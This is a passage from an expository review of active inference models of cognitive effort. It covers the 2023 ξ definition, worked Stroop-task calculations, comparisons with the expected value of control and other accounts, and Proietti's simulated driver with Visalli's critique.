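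The analysis by Garrido-Pérez and colleagues included no ratings of how hard the choices felt, and the Stroop experiment gives a reason to doubt that response time alone measures how hard a person is working. When participants in that experiment tried hard, they reported more effort and responded faster.

It might still measure how much work a choice requires from someone who is trying about as hard as usual. A drift-diffusion model can accommodate both ideas, since a person who tries harder could process the evidence faster while close options still took longer than distant ones. But something difficult isn't always effortful. Otto and colleagues give the example of a blurred image, which may be hard to make out without requiring effort. A close choice could similarly be slow because the evidence is poor and waiting for more of it takes time.

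Ratings of individual choices would help decide between these possibilities. If people find close choices effortful even when neither option is habitual, ξ leaves out part of what they feel. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues say they do not want to disprove the 2023 definition, and that a complete theory should cover both the overriding of habits and the competition between options. Their own model would also be incomplete, because like ξ it omits the effort of working out how good the options are.

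## What does the account say about the cost of deliberation?

Deliberation means choosing by working out the expected consequences of policies rather than following habit. It can be costly because it leads an agent away from what it normally does and because it takes time and energy. ξ measures the cost of departing from habit but not the time and energy used in deliberating.

### Effort as a price

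In the formula of Parr and colleagues, effort acts as a price that the agent pays for better expected outcomes. To see this, let Q stand for any way of dividing probability among the policies, and give each Q a total cost:

total cost of Q = (average of G under Q) + D_KL[Q ‖ P_E]

The average of G is low when Q favours policies with good expected outcomes, and the divergence is low when Q stays close to habit. A little algebra turns the same total into

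total cost of Q = D_KL[Q ‖ P_G] − ln Z

where Z is the sum, over all policies, of P_E × exp(−G). Z does not depend on Q, so the total is lowest when the divergence from P_G is zero, which happens only when Q equals P_G. The context-sensitive beliefs are therefore the cheapest compromise between outcomes and habit, and ξ is the part of the cost that comes from leaving the habit.

The table applies this to the earlier example of an 85% reading habit and an instruction to name the colour. G is +1 for reading and −1 for naming. The figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

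| Probability of naming the colour | Average G | Divergence from habit (nats) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (habit alone) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 57% (P_G) | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 80% | −0.60 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.90 | 0.90 |

Moving from habit to P_G lowers average G by 0.83 and takes 0.46 nats of cognitive effort, a net gain of 0.37. Becoming certain to name the colour would lower average G by 1.70 but take 1.90 nats of effort, so the agent would be worse off than if it had kept its habit. This is why it stays so undecided even though it has no doubt which answer is correct.

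On this account, an agent never expects effort to leave it worse off, because it can always keep to its habit, which takes no effort. But the penalty on effort affects only how far the agent moves from habit within a task. It gives the agent no reason to avoid effortful tasks, whereas people do avoid them, for example by giving up money to escape a hard version of the N-back. In the 2023 model, G does not include ξ, so an agent choosing between two tasks with equally good expected outcomes would have no preference for the one that took less effort.

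### The work of planning

ξ has a value only once the agent has calculated G for every policy. Parr and colleagues describe this work as a series of steps, from predicting each policy's outcomes to combining its score with habit, although they think the brain carries out the steps in parallel. ξ compares the beliefs at the end of this process with the habit at the start, and does not measure how long the process was.

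This hardly matters in the Stroop task, which has only two policies. But someone planning ten steps ahead, with two options at each step, has 1,024 sequences to consider. If the best one is what this person nearly always does, ξ will be close to zero despite the work of considering them all.

ξ therefore cannot tell an agent whether to start deliberating, since the agent learns its value only by deliberating. The formula does suggest how much planning could be worth, though. In the example the net gain was 0.37 nats, so planning would pay if the work cost less than that, assuming that someone could express time and energy in nats. With a 99% reading habit and the same goal, the net gain is only 0.04 nats, because planning raises the probability of naming the colour from 1% to just 7%. An agent with a very strong habit would then have little reason to think, even when the habit is wrong.

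### What other accounts charge for

In 2013, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed an influential cost-benefit theory called the expected value of control. As Proietti (2023) summarises it in *Hierarchical active inference for cognitive architectures*, the brain chooses a control signal by weighing the benefit it expects from controlled behaviour against the effort of exerting enough control to get it. The signal has an identity (which process or behaviour to favour) and an intensity (how strongly to favour it, meaning how far the signal moves lower-level processes away from their default settings).

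Parr and colleagues call their formulation approximately consistent with the theory of the expected value of control. Both penalize departures from a default. However, the theory includes a decision about how much control to exert, and the 2023 model does not. The model's agent combines habit with expected free energy, and the trade-off is a mathematical property of the result. The two also differ in what they count as a benefit. Proietti points out that expected free energy includes information as well as reward, so curiosity alone can justify effort.

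Butz's Resourceful Event-Predictive Inference (2022) also draws on active inference. According to Parr and colleagues, it equates effort with the mutual information between causes and their consequences, which is roughly how much an observation would reveal about the hidden state behind it. The same quantity appears in expected free energy (G), where it lowers the score of an informative policy and so can draw the agent away from its habit. Parr and colleagues conclude that the two accounts agree qualitatively, though not numerically. The agreement requires some policies to be more informative than others, because changing G by the same amount for every policy leaves ξ unchanged.

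The accounts differ over preferences. In the 2023 model, a preference for being correct can drive effort even when there is nothing to learn. This happens in the Stroop simulation, where ambiguity is about the same for both policies, so the simulation provides little evidence about the part of the theory that resembles Butz's. Butz's model covers switching between tasks, which the 2023 model leaves out because its habits are fixed. Parr and colleagues suggest that a higher level of the model could change the habits to suit the context.

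None of these comparisons includes a cost for the time spent thinking. Bénon, Lee and colleagues, including Pezzulo, come closer to including one in *The online metacognitive control of decisions*. They treat effort as the cost of the memory, attention and other resources a person uses to process information relevant to a decision, and propose that the brain invests these resources until cost and benefit balance. On this view, a long deliberation can be effortful even if it ends in the usual choice.

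### Handing control to habit

Active inference researchers had considered the cost of computation before 2023. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of an animal that has learned that pressing a lever brings food. While the lever works reliably, the animal should keep pressing it, and should search for something better only if the expected benefit exceeds the computational cost of the search. The paper adds that minimising free energy solves this problem "for free", and points to the division of free energy into accuracy and complexity. But complexity measures how much beliefs change, so a further argument would be needed to show that it also captures the cost of a search that leaves beliefs unchanged.

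Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) offer a more direct solution in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*. Their simulated foraging agent at first deliberates about everything. When the situation is stable and a choice carries no remaining uncertainty or risk, the agent stores the score it has computed for a policy and reuses it. This saves computing time, because recomputing the score in an unchanged situation would give the same result. The agent switches to habit when the habitual policy's accuracy in the current context passes a threshold.

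Here a habit lets the agent skip calculating G. In the 2023 definition, following a habit takes little effort because ξ measures effort as departure from that habit. The two advantages often occur together, but an agent that recalculates every value of G and then follows its habit has a low ξ without saving any calculation.

### A driver who needs to drop a habit

A stored habit becomes a problem when the world changes. In *Active inference and cognitive control* (2025), Proietti, Parr, Friston, Pezzulo and colleagues simulate a driver who meets unexpected challenges on a well-known route. They find that a standard active inference model can switch from deliberation to habit while the context is stable, but generally fails to switch back when the context changes.

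The theory turns on a precision parameter, γ (gamma), which sets how much weight planning has relative to habit. In the notation of the 2023 definition, the probability of each policy becomes

softmax(−γG − E)

so the original formula is the case where γ is 1. Suppose that the driver has an 85% habit of driving straight on, and that a deer on the road makes swerving better by a factor of e², the same numbers as in the Stroop example. With γ at 1, the driver swerves with a probability of 57%. With γ at 2 this rises to 91%, and with γ at 0.5 it falls to 32%.

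In *A promising new foundation for conflict and control*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, Visalli explains why the standard model gets stuck. The model adjusts γ according to whether the agent's behaviour succeeds, but that behaviour is a mixture of planning and habit. When the behaviour fails, the agent loses confidence in planning, even if habit caused the failure. In what Visalli calls a "vicious circle", the agent then relies more on habit and is more likely to fail again.

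Proietti and co-authors break the circle by adding a higher, meta-cognitive level to the model. The lower level chooses what to do. The higher level observes how the lower level's beliefs change and controls γ, so it can suspend a habit as well as let one form. To suspend a habit, it needs a reason to trust planning after a failure. Visalli describes an "optimistic simulation" that looks ahead to calculate a new, optimistic prior, so the higher level need not rely on the recent failure alone. Conflict between habit and plan prompts the higher level to consider whether to intervene, whereas in several established models it directly sets the strength of control.

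### The simulations in Proietti's thesis

An earlier version of the driving model, in Proietti's doctoral thesis, simulates a journey of 32 steps. At each step, the driver either continues straight on or dodges to the left. The model builds up the habit by counting how often the driver has chosen each policy. It also measures how surprising events are by how far they move the driver's beliefs about the state of the road. When surprise passes a threshold, the driver becomes less sure what its actions will lead to and starts to learn faster.

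Proietti ran three simulations:

- On a clear road, driving straight on gradually became a habit. The control signal γ and mental effort both declined.
- When a deer appeared without warning at step 19, conflict and effort rose, but the driver did not relearn the consequences of its actions fast enough and hit the deer at step 27.
- When a warning sign appeared at step 10, the driver was already learning faster by the time it saw the deer at step 19, and it dodged at step 24.

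The warning did not mention animals. It helped only by making the driver less confident in its routine and quicker to learn, which plausibly explains why a general warning can be useful. But the outcome depends on the modeller's choices. Proietti set the surprise threshold arbitrarily, and notes that a driver who already knew about dangerous situations could have avoided the deer in the second simulation. He also acknowledges that dodging an obstacle may be automatic, whereas the model treats it as a deliberate plan. If swerving is automatic for most drivers, the scenario illustrates the mathematics better than it represents driving.

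### A different definition of effort

To choose γ, the driver in the thesis minimises a control cost:

control cost = D_KL[softmax(−γG) ‖ P_E] + expected cost of the outcomes

The expected cost is lower when the outcomes match the driver's preferences or provide useful information. The divergence is mental effort. (The thesis leaves out the minus sign in this softmax but includes it when calculating which policy the driver will follow.) Effort now influences a decision because the driver accounts for it when setting γ.

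The thesis defines effort slightly differently from the 2023 paper. In the paper, the formula compares habit with beliefs that are already a compromise between habit and goals, whereas the thesis uses the beliefs that would follow from planning alone, at the chosen precision. The table shows both versions for the Stroop example, with γ at 1.

| Habit of reading | What the goals favour | Effort, 2023 definition (nats) | Effort, thesis definition (nats) |
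|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | naming, by e² | 0.46 | 1.33 |
| 85% | reading, by e² | 0.09 | less than 0.01 |
| 85% | neither | 0 | 0.34 |
| 99% | naming, by e² | 0.08 | 3.69 |

The thesis definition gives much the same results as the alternative that Parr and colleagues sketched but did not adopt. The smoker who struggles and gives in scores high, but an agent with no goal also scores above zero, because planning alone would then give both policies equal probability, which differs from the habit. The same happens when γ is zero and the driver ignores planning completely. The thesis describes habit as effortless, but by this formula a driver with an 85% habit would still have an effort of 0.34 nats.

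Neither version penalises the agent for calculating G. In the thesis, the driver needs G to work out what outcomes each value of γ would bring, so it must evaluate its policies before it can decide how far to trust the evaluation. Lowering γ makes planning less influential but does not reduce this computation. Proietti did simplify the simulations by reusing the values of G from the previous step, which is a small move towards the caching of Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo. A fuller account of when to deliberate would let the agent skip the evaluation when past experience suggests that it would change little. The agent would also need a way to notice, with little computation, when past experience had become a poor guide, and surprise could serve this purpose.

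### Can experiments test the driver model?

Visalli admires the attempt to explain conflict, surprise, effort and reward with one principle, but argues that the model's central assumption, that failure lowers the precision of planning, needs rigorous testing. The optimistic simulation is necessary only to escape the vicious circle that this assumption creates, so it would be unnecessary if people's confidence in planning did not work this way.

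Such a test could be difficult. Suppose people practise a response until it is habitual, and then it suddenly stops working. If they rely on the habit even more, this fits the lower level of the model, but if they start to deliberate, the higher level may have intervened. To learn much from the result, researchers would need to specify beforehand when the higher level should intervene, or find a measure of γ that does not depend on people's choices. One candidate, suggested in Proietti's thesis, is activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that earlier research links to cognitive control.

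Visalli also objects that the model does not describe how a decision unfolds within a single trial. Experiments on control rely heavily on reaction times, and conflict affects these differently in different tasks. In the Stroop task and the flanker task, where people respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours, the delay caused by conflict is larger among slower responses. In the Simon task, where people have to ignore which side of the screen a stimulus appears on, the delay is smaller among slower responses. A theory that explains control by a single precision parameter needs an account of how that parameter could produce both patterns.

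The 2023 Stroop model generates reaction times but does not represent how the decision develops over time. Visalli suggests that models in which evidence accumulates gradually could fill this gap. The drift-diffusion model of Garrido-Pérez and colleagues already combines habit and expected free energy in a gradual decision, but they applied it to the two-step task, which has no distracting stimulus to ignore.
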